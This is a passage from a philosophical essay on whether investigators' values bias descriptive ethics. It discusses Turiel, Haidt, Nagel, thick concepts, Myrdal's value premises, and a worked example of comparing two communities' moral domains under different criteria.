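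Turiel's colleagues had reason to doubt Haidt's questions. People punish breaches of convention as well as moral wrongs, so wanting to punish an act does not show which kind of rule a person thinks it broke. Haidt also did not ask whether the act would stay wrong if an authority allowed it, yet Stich describes Haidt's poorer participants as having treated the acts as wrong independently of authority. The study showed that many people condemn acts they consider harmless, but it left open whether those condemnations would count as moral judgments under Turiel's criteria.

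Other studies came closer. In 1987 Mordecai Nisan found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel considered mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name wrong everywhere, even with permission. Like most of Turiel's group, he relied on his own judgment that the acts were harmless. Berniūnas and colleagues avoided both problems in a 2016 study of Mongolian students and another study in 2020. They used stories like Haidt's, such as someone cleaning a toilet with the national flag or defecating in a Buddhist temple. They asked participants whether anyone was harmed, and whether the act would still be wrong in another country or if an authority allowed it. For many of the acts they considered harmless, participants still gave the answers that Turiel's group treats as moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a real challenge to Turiel's definition,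 but more such studies are needed to settle the matter.

In 2014, Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin offered an interpretation more favourable to Turiel. They pointed out that people have to imagine a different society to see that wearing pyjamas to work would upset nobody if everybody accepted it. In their experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that such acts would still be wrong if the whole culture agreed to allow them. They suggested that the class difference Haidt had found might come from poorer participants' cognitive limitations rather than from different values.

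The researchers did not test this on richer and poorer people, so it remains a guess. It also shows how much an interpretation can depend on the criterion. A shop assistant who says that wearing pyjamas at work would be wrong even if everyone had agreed to allow it may have failed to imagine that agreement, or she may believe that people owe their work some dignity. Researchers who already regard dress as a convention will find the first explanation easier to accept. They could check it by asking her to describe the imagined society before she judges it.

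### The charge of political bias

In 2007 Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed a political explanation for the narrow definition. They wrote that students of morality "are often biased by their own moral commitments". Most psychologists were politically liberal, and Haidt and Joseph, who counted themselves among the liberals, thought this had led the field to reduce morality to harm and fairness. For most cultures, and for conservatives in the West, morality also included loyalty, authority and purity.

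They supported the charge by citing rules about clothing, food, gender roles and forms of address that people in other cultures care about deeply. Stich found this puzzling, because the psychologists they accused knew that such rules exist and that people care about them. The dispute was over whether the rules are moral rules, and examples can't settle that without an account of what makes a rule moral.

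Stich's reply shows that Haidt and Joseph had not proved the definition too narrow, but they might still have been right about why psychologists adopted it. Whether a definition is correct doesn't show whether bias led someone to adopt it. To support the charge of bias, Haidt and Joseph needed evidence that liberal researchers would have defined morality differently with different politics.

Most of these researchers were liberal and used a narrow definition of morality, but this is weak evidence that their politics influenced the definition. Turiel's group mostly studied children, for whom hitting and school rules are convenient examples. Several of its members also learned the definition from Turiel, who had learned from Kohlberg. If ten psychologists learn a definition from the same teacher, their agreement is little more evidence of political influence than the teacher's choice alone.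 It would help to compare them with conservative psychologists trained in the same tradition, but the field has few conservatives.

Haidt doesn't fit his own accusation well, since he was a liberal who argued for the wider domain. This doesn't refute Hogan, who wrote of "almost all" scholars and of a tendency that some may overcome. If Haidt's definition expressed a liberal preference for tolerating other ways of life, then liberal values would fit either definition, just as an investigator's values could fit either reading of Jones.

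### Experiments on researchers

Experiments on researchers can give better evidence about cause. In a study by Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists each reviewed one of two versions of a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists came out as psychologically healthier or less healthy than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists came out healthier. In a later experiment by Henning Finseraas and colleagues, Norwegian researchers likewise judged a research design to be better when its results had left-liberal implications.

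Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries. The economists read statements by well-known figures and said how far they agreed, but the researchers had randomly varied the name attached to each statement. Agreement fell when a statement seemed to come from a less mainstream source. Because the names were random, this drop shows that something other than the content affected the judgements. However, the experiment concerns how scholars evaluate other people's work, not how they design their own.

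A project with 71 research teams bears more directly on research design. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave every team the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The results varied widely, and Breznau and colleagues attributed much of the variation to idiosyncratic differences between teams. Before starting work, the participants had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed, and Borjas and Breznau returned to these answers in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026).

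Borjas and Breznau compared 1,253 estimates of immigration's effect on support for social programmes. Among those from teams that favoured tougher immigration laws, 11.9 per cent showed a statistically significant negative effect, against 2.8 per cent among those from teams that favoured relaxed laws. The average difference between these teams' estimates was small in the raw data, but it grew after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted difference. One was whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, either of which a researcher could defend. Another was which countries to include.

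If the finding holds, it is close to what Hogan suspects, because the researchers' preferences affected their results through decisions that look purely technical. Borjas and Breznau acknowledged that they could not tell whether the researchers steered their results consciously. They called their analysis exploratory and noted that only nine teams opposed immigration and that political views were not randomly assigned.

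The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon disputed the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They objected that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 statistical models and found a significant effect only in the one Borjas and Breznau had preferred and in two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied any coding error and stood by their conclusions.

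The count of 81 failures out of 84 depends on which models the researchers thought worth trying. So does the count Borjas and Breznau had reported, in which the effect reached a looser threshold of significance in 88 per cent of 883 models. The criticism about the four teams is more serious, since a sizeable real effect should not disappear when a few teams are added back to the analysis. But with so few teams opposed to immigration, a modest effect could exist and go undetected. The experiment leaves it uncertain whether the teams' politics affected their designs.

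A reader of the blog post raised a more basic doubt about which result an ideological researcher would have wanted, similar to the doubt about what Hogan's premise predicts. Some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare programmes, while many left-wing academics favour immigration but want support for those programmes to continue.

Choosing a definition may leave more room for preference than choosing a statistical model, because a psychologist can usually keep her definition whatever the data show, as Turiel's group did with incest. The closest parallel is probably Abramowitz's experiment, in which reviewers approved of a method partly because they liked the conclusion it led to. A psychologist might similarly approve of a criterion of the moral because it puts the rules she thinks belong there in the moral domain. But an experiment about student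 activists can show only that psychologists are capable of this kind of bias, not how often it has determined what they count as morality.

A more direct test would be to give moral psychologists an interview transcript and ask whether the speaker was making a moral judgement. The speaker would condemn burning a flag in private, say that it harmed nobody, and insist that it would be wrong everywhere, no matter who allowed it. Half the psychologists, chosen at random, would read about a national flag and the other half about a rainbow flag, in otherwise identical transcripts. If liberal psychologists classed the judgement as moral more often when the flag was a rainbow one, and conservatives more often when it was a national one, that would be good evidence for Hogan's fourth premise.

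## Whether value-guided selection spoils the description

If the experiment with the two flags came out as Hogan would expect, it would show that psychologists' politics affect which judgements they class as moral, but not that they describe those judgements badly. A geologist may study volcanoes because one buried her home town, without anyone trusting her measurements less. Hogan's fifth premise concerns what investigators report. Some philosophers think that a scholar's values can determine what she studies without damaging her account of it.

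### Choosing a subject and judging it

The German sociologist Max Weber held that social scientists must understand the values of the people they study, but that their role as scientists does not include approving or disapproving of those values. He also thought that social scientists' own values shape what they study. In a passage that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel quotes in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), Weber argues that only a small part of reality is significant to us, that it is significant because of its connection with our values, and that no investigation free of presuppositions could discover which part it is. Weber called this connection value-relevance. For example, a historian may write about medieval bishops' views on abortion and ignore their views on fishponds because abortion matters to her and her readers. She has used her values to choose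 a subject without yet judging the bishops.

Nagel accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that it sets the social sciences apart. A physiologist who studies how the body keeps a constant temperature has also chosen something that interests human beings. An economist who loves free markets may gather evidence about what sustains them, and other economists can assess that evidence without sharing his enthusiasm.

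This works well for a choice between subjects. The imagined chapter on the second town raises a further problem, because its author left out funeral dress but called the chapter "The ethics of the second town". Her readers therefore took the omission as information about the town. They would have drawn no conclusion about funerals if she had called it "Rules about property in the second town". A physiologist who studied only body temperature and called his book *How the Body Works* would mislead people in the same way. Selection by values does no harm as long as an investigator makes claims only about the material she selected.

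### Anaemia and the yellow suit

Nagel thought that people who call a value-free social science impossible often confuse two kinds of value judgement. He used anaemia to illustrate the difference. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and so is less able to keep its temperature constant. "Normal" is a little vague, because the number varies with an animal's age and the altitude where it lives. An investigator therefore has to judge whether her evidence justifies calling an animal anaemic. Nagel called this a characterizing value judgement, an estimate of how far something fits a recognised type. If she adds that anaemia is a bad condition, she makes an appraising value judgement, which expresses approval or disapproval.

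We can describe a condition without evaluating it. For example, someone can judge that an animal is anaemic without deploring its anaemia, though they can't consistently deplore the anaemia without making that judgment.

"This rule belongs to their morality" looks like a characterizing judgement. The investigator in the second town compares the interviews with a standard, perhaps authority independence. She may find that nine people in ten think the family had no power to permit the yellow suit, and conclude that the rule fits the standard well. She can then call the rule a superstition, admire it, or give no opinion of it.

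But Nagel's definition of a characterizing judgement requires a type that people commonly recognise and have defined more or less clearly. Anaemia meets this condition, but morality does not, since Hare, Baier and Turiel propose rival criteria for it. The investigator's sentence is therefore a characterizing judgement only once she has said which criterion she is using.

Even if the criterion itself has a moral history, as Hufendiek suspects of the emphasis on guilt, the interest that explains why we have a concept need not influence each use of it. The concept of anaemia probably has such a history too, in a mild way. People named a shortage of red blood cells because it harms creatures they care about, and they have no everyday word for a count slightly above average. Yet we don't take a vet's diagnosis of anaemia as an expression of her sympathies.

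Values could also affect how much evidence an investigator asks for. Nagel imagines a test in which three of a hundred guinea pigs fall gravely ill after eating a new medicine. Whether the experimenter should conclude that the medicine is toxic depends partly on whether he thinks it worse to endanger patients or to scrap a harmless batch. The investigator of Hogan's Jones also risks two mistakes, crediting him with a conviction he does not hold or missing one that he does. If she thinks it insulting to portray people as moralising about hats, she may want ten interviews before reporting that they do it and only one before reporting that they don't. Her descriptions would then be biased even if her criterion and interviews were sound.

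Nagel replies that many inquiries have no such stakes. A sociologist estimating how many marriages are childless, for example, may care only about getting the number right. Nagel adds that only examining actual inquiries can show whether special values enter into the weighing of evidence. He also thinks it is beyond serious dispute that social scientists often import their own values into their analyses. He denies only that they must, so his reply does not refute Hogan's fifth premise as a claim about what usually happens.

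Nagel's distinction does not depend on a particular view of moral language, although the philosopher Franco explores the links between mid-century arguments for neutral science, including Nagel's, and Stevenson's theory that moral judgements express attitudes. Someone who believes in moral facts can use the distinction just as well. She can accept that the town condemns yellow suits and treat whether they are wrong as a separate question of fact.

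### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The political philosopher Leo Strauss, whom Nagel quotes at length, imagined a strictly factual report on a concentration camp. It would list what the guards did, and perhaps their motives, but would not use the word "cruel". Strauss thought any reader would see that the acts were cruel and that the report would be "a bitter satire". He concluded that a social scientist who avoids value judgements would fail to present the facts faithfully.

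"Cruel" is a thick concept, one that seems to describe and evaluate at once. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that the world guides our use of such concepts, since not every bad act is cruel. He also thought that they guide action, since an act's cruelty often gives someone a reason not to do it. Thin concepts such as "wrong" describe much less. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers have used thick concepts to challenge a sharp division between fact and value, and Putnam devotes a chapter of *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004) to how the two are entangled. If fact and value are inseparable in such words, an investigator who uses them cannot describe a morality without evaluating something.

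Nagel grants Strauss that sociologists who call an attitude cruel or mercenary usually express disapproval, sometimes without noticing. He points out that physicists do the same when they call a pump inefficient. He sees no reason in either case to think that the description and the disapproval are inseparable in principle. A sociologist could say, for instance, that by "mercenary" she means worshipping a god only in return for favours, and then ask whether a particular community does so.

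Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that description and evaluation are more closely connected than this. A remark that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude by definition, and to call it rude is to condemn it. So anyone who accepts the description is committed to the condemnation.

A common reply applies the same reasoning to "lewd", a word that carries values many people reject. By that reasoning, a dance that is an overt sexual display is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. But someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can agree that the dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. At most she must accept that it is lewd in some neutral sense, which she can signal with inverted commas or a tone of voice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether this refutes Foot, since dried plums are prunes even if someone refuses to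 call them that.

Descriptive ethics can leave that dispute unresolved. An investigator can write "The villagers considered the dance lewd" instead of "The dance was lewd", so that any condemnation in the word is the villagers'. In the same way, an unbeliever can report that medieval bishops held abortion to be a grave sin. Strauss's example is harder because it concerns the investigator's own description of events. Even there, she could report what the guards did and what they thought they were doing, and also calling them cruel would not make her report on their morality less accurate.

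An investigator needs to know more than a thick concept's definition to report it well. To know whether the villagers would call an unfamiliar dance lewd, she has to understand the idea of decency that makes the word useful to them. Williams thought that a sympathetic observer could learn to follow and anticipate people's use of such a concept without adopting it herself. That seems right, since many atheists can predict quite well what their religious relatives will find blasphemous. But this takes effort, and an investigator who finds the villagers' sexual morality repellent may not make that effort. Her values would then have spoiled the description by making her a worse listener, regardless of how thick concepts combine fact and value.

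### Abend's complaint about thin concepts

The sociologist Gabriel Abend holds that moral psychologists have mostly avoided these difficulties by not studying thick concepts. In *Thick Concepts and the Moral Brain* (2011), he argued that they typically ask participants whether an action is right, appropriate or permissible, so we learn nothing from their experiments about how people think with concepts such as cruelty, dignity, exploitation or fanaticism.

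Abend widened the complaint in *What the Science of Morality Doesn't Say about Morality* (2014). In the standard experiment, someone in a scanner or at a computer reads about an imaginary situation and gives a clear verdict on an action. He doubts that this is a good sample of moral life. People also live for years with moral questions they never answer, urge their friends not to lie, tell stories about their families, admire saints and hope to become more honest. The experiments leave out the context in which people do these things. A participant asked whether to sacrifice a stranger to save several people may reasonably want to know whether the stranger is a medical researcher or a dictator.

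FitzGerald and Goldie's *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology* uses an online BBC article about British politicians' expenses as evidence that thick concepts are common. The article contains many thick terms, including "prurient", "idle" and "screwy", but only one word from the paper's list of thin terms, "imprudent", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as thick. One article is weak evidence, but most newspaper columns would probably give a similar result.

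Abend's explanation for the narrow focus is relevant to Hogan's argument. He thinks researchers took their picture of morality from consequentialism and deontology, the family of theories that treats duty or right action as basic. Buddhists, existentialists and virtue ethicists would probably find the quarrel between the two schools pointless. Abend writes that by adopting what the schools have in common, scientists are "unwittingly taking sides on a substantive issue in ethics".

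Abend is persuasive that the experiments are narrow, but he overstates how far they take sides. A virtue ethicist can accept a finding about what people with a certain brain injury consider permissible and still think that permissibility is a minor part of ethics. She has reason to object when researchers draw conclusions about morality in general. Abend quotes the neuroscientist Jorge Moll and his colleagues, who wrote in 2003 that recent evidence had shown morality to be "grounded in the brain". Abend holds that such research supports conclusions only about the kind of judgement it examined. He wants scientists who hope to learn about morality in general to study many other parts of moral life too, using the methods of anthropology and history as well as those of psychology and neuroscience. The narrow focus also need not come from anybody's moral preferences, since a participant in a scanner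 can press a button for "permissible" far more easily than she can tell a story.

Leaving out thick words can also lose evidence that an investigator needs. If an experimenter asked whether it was "okay" to wear a yellow suit to the funeral, mourners in both towns might say no, and the experimenter would record no difference between them. In their own words, mourners in the first town might call the man clueless, while those in the second might call the suit a desecration. Those words would suggest that the first town saw a breach of etiquette and the second a moral wrong.

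### Agreement or only understanding

Another objection to the separation concerns how anyone recognises a foreign morality. The philosopher Donald Davidson considered how an interpreter could understand people whose language she does not know. She cannot tell what their sentences mean without some idea of what they believe, or vice versa. Under Davidson's principle of charity, she must begin by assuming that they are largely consistent and largely right by her own standards. For example, if nearly everything a man says about "cows" is false of cows, he is probably talking about something else.

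Michele Moody-Adams makes the related argument in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that people who disagree about the gravest moral questions still share much moral common ground, and she regards ethical inquiry as a kind of interpretive ethnography. She argues mainly against relativists and, according to Feleppa's (2000) review, hopes to establish "a plausible conception of moral objectivity". If we can recognise a foreign morality only by finding much of it intelligible by our own standards, an investigator never has a neutral record of it to compare with her own views, because her sense of what matters has already helped shape the record.

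How serious this is depends on whether the interpreter has to agree with the people she interprets or only understand them. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity*, describe versions of charity that give different answers. In some versions, the interpreter assigns people the beliefs and desires that make them as coherent as possible. In Robert Williams's version, she also tries to make their thoughts and actions reasonable in substance.

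In the second town, coherence is easy to find, because mourners who believe that the dead can be wronged have a reason to be angry about the yellow suit. The investigator can see this even if she thinks the dead cannot be harmed. But if she also insists that their anger be reasonable in substance, she may decide that they are really protecting the family's feelings. This would bring their views closer to hers, although it conflicts with their statement that the family had no power to permit the suit.

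Understanding does seem to require some agreement. Suppose the mourners had a word that they used only for acts they boasted about and rewarded. No translator would render it as "wrong", even if dictionaries gave that translation. The translator and the mourners must roughly agree on what follows from calling an act wrong, for example that it gives people a reason to object. They probably also need to agree on some clear cases, such as the punch in the face that nearly all the Mongolian students condemned. They don't need to agree about yellow suits, abortion or the state.

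The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer (2023), in *Moral and Political Philosophy*, gives three reasons why an interpreter might rely on moral assumptions about the people she studies. The assumptions may help her predict and explain what they do, make them seem less unfamiliar, or make them look reasonable or good to outsiders who are inclined to think badly of them. The third use is more dangerous for description than the first. She will drop an assumption adopted for prediction when the predictions fail, but she has a motive to keep one adopted to improve a people's reputation, even when it leads her to leave out their cruellest rules.

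Charity is also of limited help to an interpreter. Turiel and Shweder both found the Hindus of Bhubaneswar intelligible. Turiel's reading maximises their moral agreement with Americans but requires more disagreement about facts, such as what happens to souls. A general instruction to find people mostly right does not specify which kind of disagreement to prefer, so an investigator could follow it and still choose according to her own values.

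A subtler problem arises when an investigator reports agreement among moralities as a finding. If she cannot see the point of a rule, as with Foot's hand-clasping, she may decline to call it moral. If she then reports that all the moralities she studied share her concern with human welfare, her way of recognising moralities has partly guaranteed that result. Moody-Adams could fairly reply that a morality nobody can recognise is not a counterexample, since nobody can report it. But investigators differ in what they find intelligible. A devout anthropologist may see the point of a purity rule that baffles a secular one, so the secular one's list of moralities will look more uniform.

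McPherson and Plunkett discuss charity because it seems to threaten a distinction they draw. They separate the study of actual normative thought and talk, including what its words mean and how it fits into the world, from the evaluation of normative concepts, including whether they are good and what might replace them. The study succeeds if it explains how people think, while the evaluation succeeds if it shows which concepts people should use. Frankena drew a similar contrast for the concept of morality alone, but McPherson and Plunkett apply theirs to all normative concepts.

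If facts about what is reasonable help determine what people mean, an investigator may have to consult values just to find out what they think. McPherson and Plunkett argue that the two projects are still different. They imagine a critic inspired by Nietzsche who accepts that any concept playing the role of our concept of morality must apply to the same things as ours. She might conclude that we should avoid concepts with that role. Another theorist could agree with her about meaning but reject her advice. Similarly, an interpreter can use her own moral understanding to work out what the second town believes without settling whether the town would be better off without that belief.

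### Is "a wider morality" a mixed claim?

"Group A has a wider morality than group B" sounds like a measurement but might be a mixed claim, like those Hufendiek finds in theories of how morality began. Shweder said something like this about Bhubaneswar and Chicago, and readers could draw similar comparisons from Levine and colleagues' results.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova requires such a claim to state a causal or statistical relation and to contain a term whose definition includes a value judgement. The comparison of A and B meets the first condition because it relates group membership to how many rules members treat as moral.

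Whether it meets the second depends on the definition of "morality". Suppose an investigator asks both groups about the same twenty rules. Members of A call twelve of them moral and members of B call eight moral, so A has the wider morality by their own usage. If she counts the rules each group treats as binding whatever those in charge say, she finds nine for A and eleven for B, so B has the wider morality. She had to decide that usage or authority independence was worth counting, but neither count presupposes a view about how anyone should live. If she counts only rules that are for the good of everyone alike, as Baier proposed, the claim is clearly mixed, because she relies on an ideal of impartiality and has to judge for herself what is good for everyone.

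Alexandrova notes that psychologists define well-being as happiness, as satisfaction with one's life or as good functioning. Because well-being is by its nature good to have, each definition implies something about what is good for people. Having a wide morality, by contrast, is not by its nature good. A liberal may think that a group with many moral rules is oppressively moralistic, and a conservative may think that it takes life seriously, but they can agree on how many rules it has. Frankena's contrast between "non-moral" and "immoral" therefore helps keep many comparisons of moralities free of value judgments, but it cannot do the same for claims about well-being.

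Alexandrova would add that a claim can be mixed even if the scientist who makes it never thought about values, because someone who follows a standard procedure takes on the commitments of the people who designed it. Psychologists who use Turiel's definition might thus inherit Kohlberg's devotion to justice. But what they inherit depends on what would make the procedure valid. A measure of well-being is valid only if it captures what is good for people. A test of the moral domain, by contrast, might be valid because it marks off judgements that children learn and apply in a distinctive way. A psychologist could use the test for that reason even if its inventor had a moral reason for it.

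The list of rules can cause more trouble than the definition. Forty of the fifty rules in Levine and colleagues' main study came from religious communities. If Muslims class more of the fifty as moral than secular Americans do, they have a wider moral domain on that list. A list with forty rules about recycling, pronouns, tipping and the treatment of animals might reverse the order. An investigator who wanted to show that religious people moralise more, or less, could choose a list that gave that result, even if every participant answered sincerely. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. By that standard, it would clearly be illegitimate to choose a list in order to get a particular ranking, but not to choose one because nobody had yet studied those rules.

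An investigator can make the comparison conditional by saying that if morality consists of rules that people treat as independent of authority, then B's morality is wider than A's on this list. Alexandrova reads Nagel as recommending this kind of rewording. She objects that it only moves the value judgement to another stage, because scientists must still decide which definition to put after the "if". They cannot use the community's own definition, because its members disagree, or every definition, because there are too many. She also does not think they should leave the choice to philosophers, because scientists learn about values from the facts they study. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to children's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

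Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that the choice need not express the scientists' own values. They could use the definition that most members of a community accept, report how many accept each one, or pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet. He adds that if scientists state their definitions explicitly, other people can assess the conclusions without endorsing the values behind them. Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, takes a middle position. He recommends conditional claims because they prevent misunderstanding. For example, an economist who finds that people's self-described class predicts their savings should specify that class was self-described, or a colleague who defines class by occupation may misuse the result. But Holroyd thinks that choosing the definition still depends on values, including non-epistemic ones.

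Peters has the stronger argument about truth. If B treats eleven rules as independent of authority and A treats nine that way, the conditional comparison is true whatever led the investigator to make it. But Alexandrova's worry about what she calls imposition remains, where scientists measure people by a standard that those people have good reason to reject. If an investigator counted only convictions about harm and reported that Mormons have few moral convictions, Mormons could complain. The report might be unfair to them even if it contained no false statement, especially if newspapers left out the condition about what counts as moral.

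Alexandrova and Peters also disagree about whether mixed claims involve anything beyond Weber's value-relevance. Peters thinks that when scientists define well-being as life satisfaction, they are simply choosing to study life satisfaction and not happiness. On this view, Turiel chose to study concerns about harm, justice and rights, much as a historian might choose to study abortion rather than fishponds. But Turiel also kept the name "morality", and that word matters to people in a way that "concerns about harm, justice and rights" does not. By McPherson and Plunkett's distinction, counting the concerns is part of studying how people think, while deciding that they deserve the name is part of evaluating concepts. No count can settle that decision, though one may show that the name is useful for psychology.

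### What survives of the three conclusions

The weakest conclusion, that choosing a criterion is normative in some sense, still holds after all three arguments, though the argument from thick concepts adds little to it. An investigator can report "lewd" or "blasphemous" without endorsing either, so thick concepts do not show that moral preferences drive her choice of criterion. Abend identifies a distortion, but only in sweeping claims about morality that are based on judgements about permissibility. Convenience could explain those claims as well as moral preference could.

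The argument from interpretation supports part of the stronger conclusion. An investigator has to rely on her own sense of what could matter to people, and this influences which rules she recognises as moral. But she can find a rule intelligible without preferring it. She distorts the description only when she adjusts her account of people's beliefs to suit herself, or reports agreement as a discovery when her method required it.

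Mixed claims support the conclusion about moral preference only if the definition contains a moral ideal, as Baier's does, and the investigator chose the definition because of that ideal. They do not support the conclusion that findings are distorted, because a comparison can be true relative to a definition chosen for moral reasons. The comparison becomes misleading when readers take it as a comparison of morality as such.

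## Making the distinction explicit at each step

An investigator can avoid misleading readers about "morality as such" by telling them what she counted as moral. Similarly, Hogan thinks scholars should keep the difference between descriptive and normative ethics in mind and make it "as clear and explicit as possible at each point" of an analysis, to limit confusion between the two.

Clearly labeling each statement as a description, a definition or a value judgment can keep readers from mistaking a report that villagers condemn a practice for the investigator's own condemnation of it, or a definition for a discovery. But an investigator who labels every sentence correctly may still let her preferences influence which rules she notices and how she interprets an interview. Labels would reduce that influence only if writing them changed how she works.

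Hogan does not explain what his advice involves in practice. A Swedish economist had proposed a similar remedy in more detail almost eighty years earlier.

### Myrdal's value premises

Gunnar Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations in the United States, wrote that he knew of no research on the subject free of value judgements. Authors who promised only facts expressed their judgements through loaded words they never defined. Editors tried to remove bias by softening phrases and cutting practical conclusions. Myrdal thought this was hopeless, because hidden valuations enter research at every stage, from planning to presentation. He also counted it as a bias when an author who had written something unfavourable about a region looked for something favourable to balance it. He proposed stating the valuations as explicit premises of the study, and believed there was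 "no other device for excluding biases".

Myrdal's best evidence that values enter early is that an investigator must make many choices before she has any facts. To measure "real wages" in a town, for example, she has to choose between hourly and annual pay, and decide whether something counts as a necessity if dieticians recommend it but few people there buy it. If she compares black and white Americans, she can compare them directly or allow for the concentration of black workers in worse-paid jobs and poorer regions. Myrdal thought no ideal index could exist, because the right weights depend on what she wants to know. The right way to measure the size of a group's moral domain also depends on what the investigator wants to know.

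In *The place of values in social policy* (1972), Myrdal prefers to speak of "valuations" and reserves the term "value-premises" for valuations that a researcher has defined and made explicit for use in research. The researcher need not share them. Someone who cares little about equality could still ask how well American schools promote it. Myrdal wanted the premises to be specific, mutually consistent and achievable. He also wanted researchers to choose them for their relevance, which meant that actual people held them. Because people in any society hold incompatible valuations, a study should ideally use several alternative sets. If only one set was practical, Myrdal wanted the author to remember that another might change both the conclusions and the direction of the research.

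Unlike Hogan, Myrdal wanted social scientists to recommend policies, and he thought they needed value premises to do it rationally. Caldas and Neves report that he stopped believing in a body of scientific knowledge independent of all valuations. They also quote the opening of his 1969 book *Objectivity in Social Research*, where he describes the search for "objective" truth as the ethos of social science. These positions are compatible if objectivity means that readers can see what a conclusion depends on. In that case, an investigator with no policy to recommend can still borrow the method, substituting her criterion of the moral for the value premise.

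### Two communities and three counts

Suppose an investigator wants to know which of two communities has the larger moral domain. Members of Community A condemn 20 of the acts on her list, of which 12 harm someone and 8, such as eating certain foods or wearing certain colours, are harmless. They say that all 12 harmful acts and 6 of the harmless ones would be wrong whatever the authorities said, but their nearest word for "immoral" covers only 8 of the 20. Members of Community B condemn 14 acts, 12 of them harmful. They say that only those 12 would be wrong whatever the authorities said, but their nearest word for "immoral" covers all 14.

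| Criterion of the moral | Community A | Community B | Larger moral domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: the act harms someone | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Formal: the act is wrong whatever authorities say | 18 | 12 | A |
| Local usage: the nearest word for "immoral" covers it | 8 | 14 | B |

All three rows are accurate, so an investigator could publish whichever she liked best without stating a falsehood. She should therefore name her criterion before she counts, and give her reason for choosing it. For example, she might choose authority independence because she wants to know which prohibitions a government could lift by decree. Readers can then judge whether the criterion suits that purpose without knowing her moral views.

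The content criterion doesn't specify who decides what is harmful. In the table, the investigator decided. If members of A believe that 3 of the 8 "harmless" acts injure the dead, a count based on their own beliefs would give A 15 and B 12. Turiel and Shweder disagreed in a similar way about the widow who ate fish. The investigator should therefore say whose idea of harm she used, and not call an act harmless when she means that she sees no harm in it.

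She also has to explain how she chose the acts. The difference between 18 and 12 on the formal test comes from six harmless acts. If she had left food and clothing off her list because she found them trivial, both communities would have scored 12, and she would have reported that they were alike. She can't disclose an omission she hasn't noticed, but she can say where the list came from. She could also reduce the risk of missing something by asking people in both communities to suggest acts and drawing from their suggestions at random.

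The wording of the questions matters just as much. "Whatever the authorities say" could refer to the village council, the state or God. A devout member of A might say that no council could permit the forbidden foods but that God could, so the count might fall from 18 to 12 if the interviewer asked about God. The investigator should print the exact questions and keep the word "moral" out of them unless she is studying how people use it. When Dahl reviews earlier research, he similarly writes about judgements of right and wrong, so that his conclusions about the evidence do not depend on his own definition of morality.

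Even identical questions can produce different answers if interviewers expect different things. *The Philosophical Importance of the Rosenthal Effect*, by Michael Martin, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his colleagues asked people to rate photographs of faces from -10 to +10 for how far each person had recently failed or succeeded. Some experimenters had been led to expect an average of about +5, and others -5. All read out the same instructions, but raters averaged +0.40 with the first group of experimenters and -0.08 with the second. This difference is small compared with the ten points between the expectations, but it could still matter in interviews where many people are undecided. The investigator would therefore do well to hire interviewers who don't know what she hopes to find.

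After the interviews, someone has to code the answers. Suppose a man in community A says of a forbidden food, "The elders would never allow it." He may mean that eating it is wrong whatever the elders say, or he may be refusing to imagine that they could permit it. A coder who thinks of A as superstitious may choose the first reading without hesitation. The investigator can write a rule for such answers before seeing any, and give the transcripts to two coders who do not know which community each came from.

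Investigators who compare the totals must also choose between counts and shares. On the formal test, A's moral domain contains one and a half times as many acts as B's. But it makes up 90 per cent of the acts A condemns, and B's makes up about 86 per cent of the acts B condemns, so the communities hardly differ in how much of their disapproval is independent of authority. By content, the counts are equal, but the shares are 60 per cent for A and about 86 per cent for B.

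Totals also don't show which acts they include. A's word for "immoral" covers 8 acts, of which anywhere from 0 to 8 could be harmful. If it covers exactly the 8 harmless acts, the content criterion and local usage have no acts in common. A reader who saw only the totals would probably assume that the smaller set was inside the larger one. The investigator can prevent this misreading by publishing the results for each act.

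The investigator can then conclude that, on this list, members of A regard more acts as wrong independently of authority than members of B do. Nagel discusses a similar kind of statement in physics. A physicist reports the speed of light in water for a particular system of units, procedure and set of conditions, and mentioning them does not make her result less objective. If the investigator adds that A is intolerant, or that its members take life more seriously, she has begun to do normative ethics and should say so.

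Disclosing a criterion in descriptive ethics achieves less than disclosing a unit in physics. Anyone can convert metres into feet, but no formula converts A's 18 into its 8. A reader who learns the investigator's criterion knows what her number means, but if he prefers another criterion, he can work out the number he wants only if she has collected and published the answers that criterion requires.

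### How Hogan's own chapter fares

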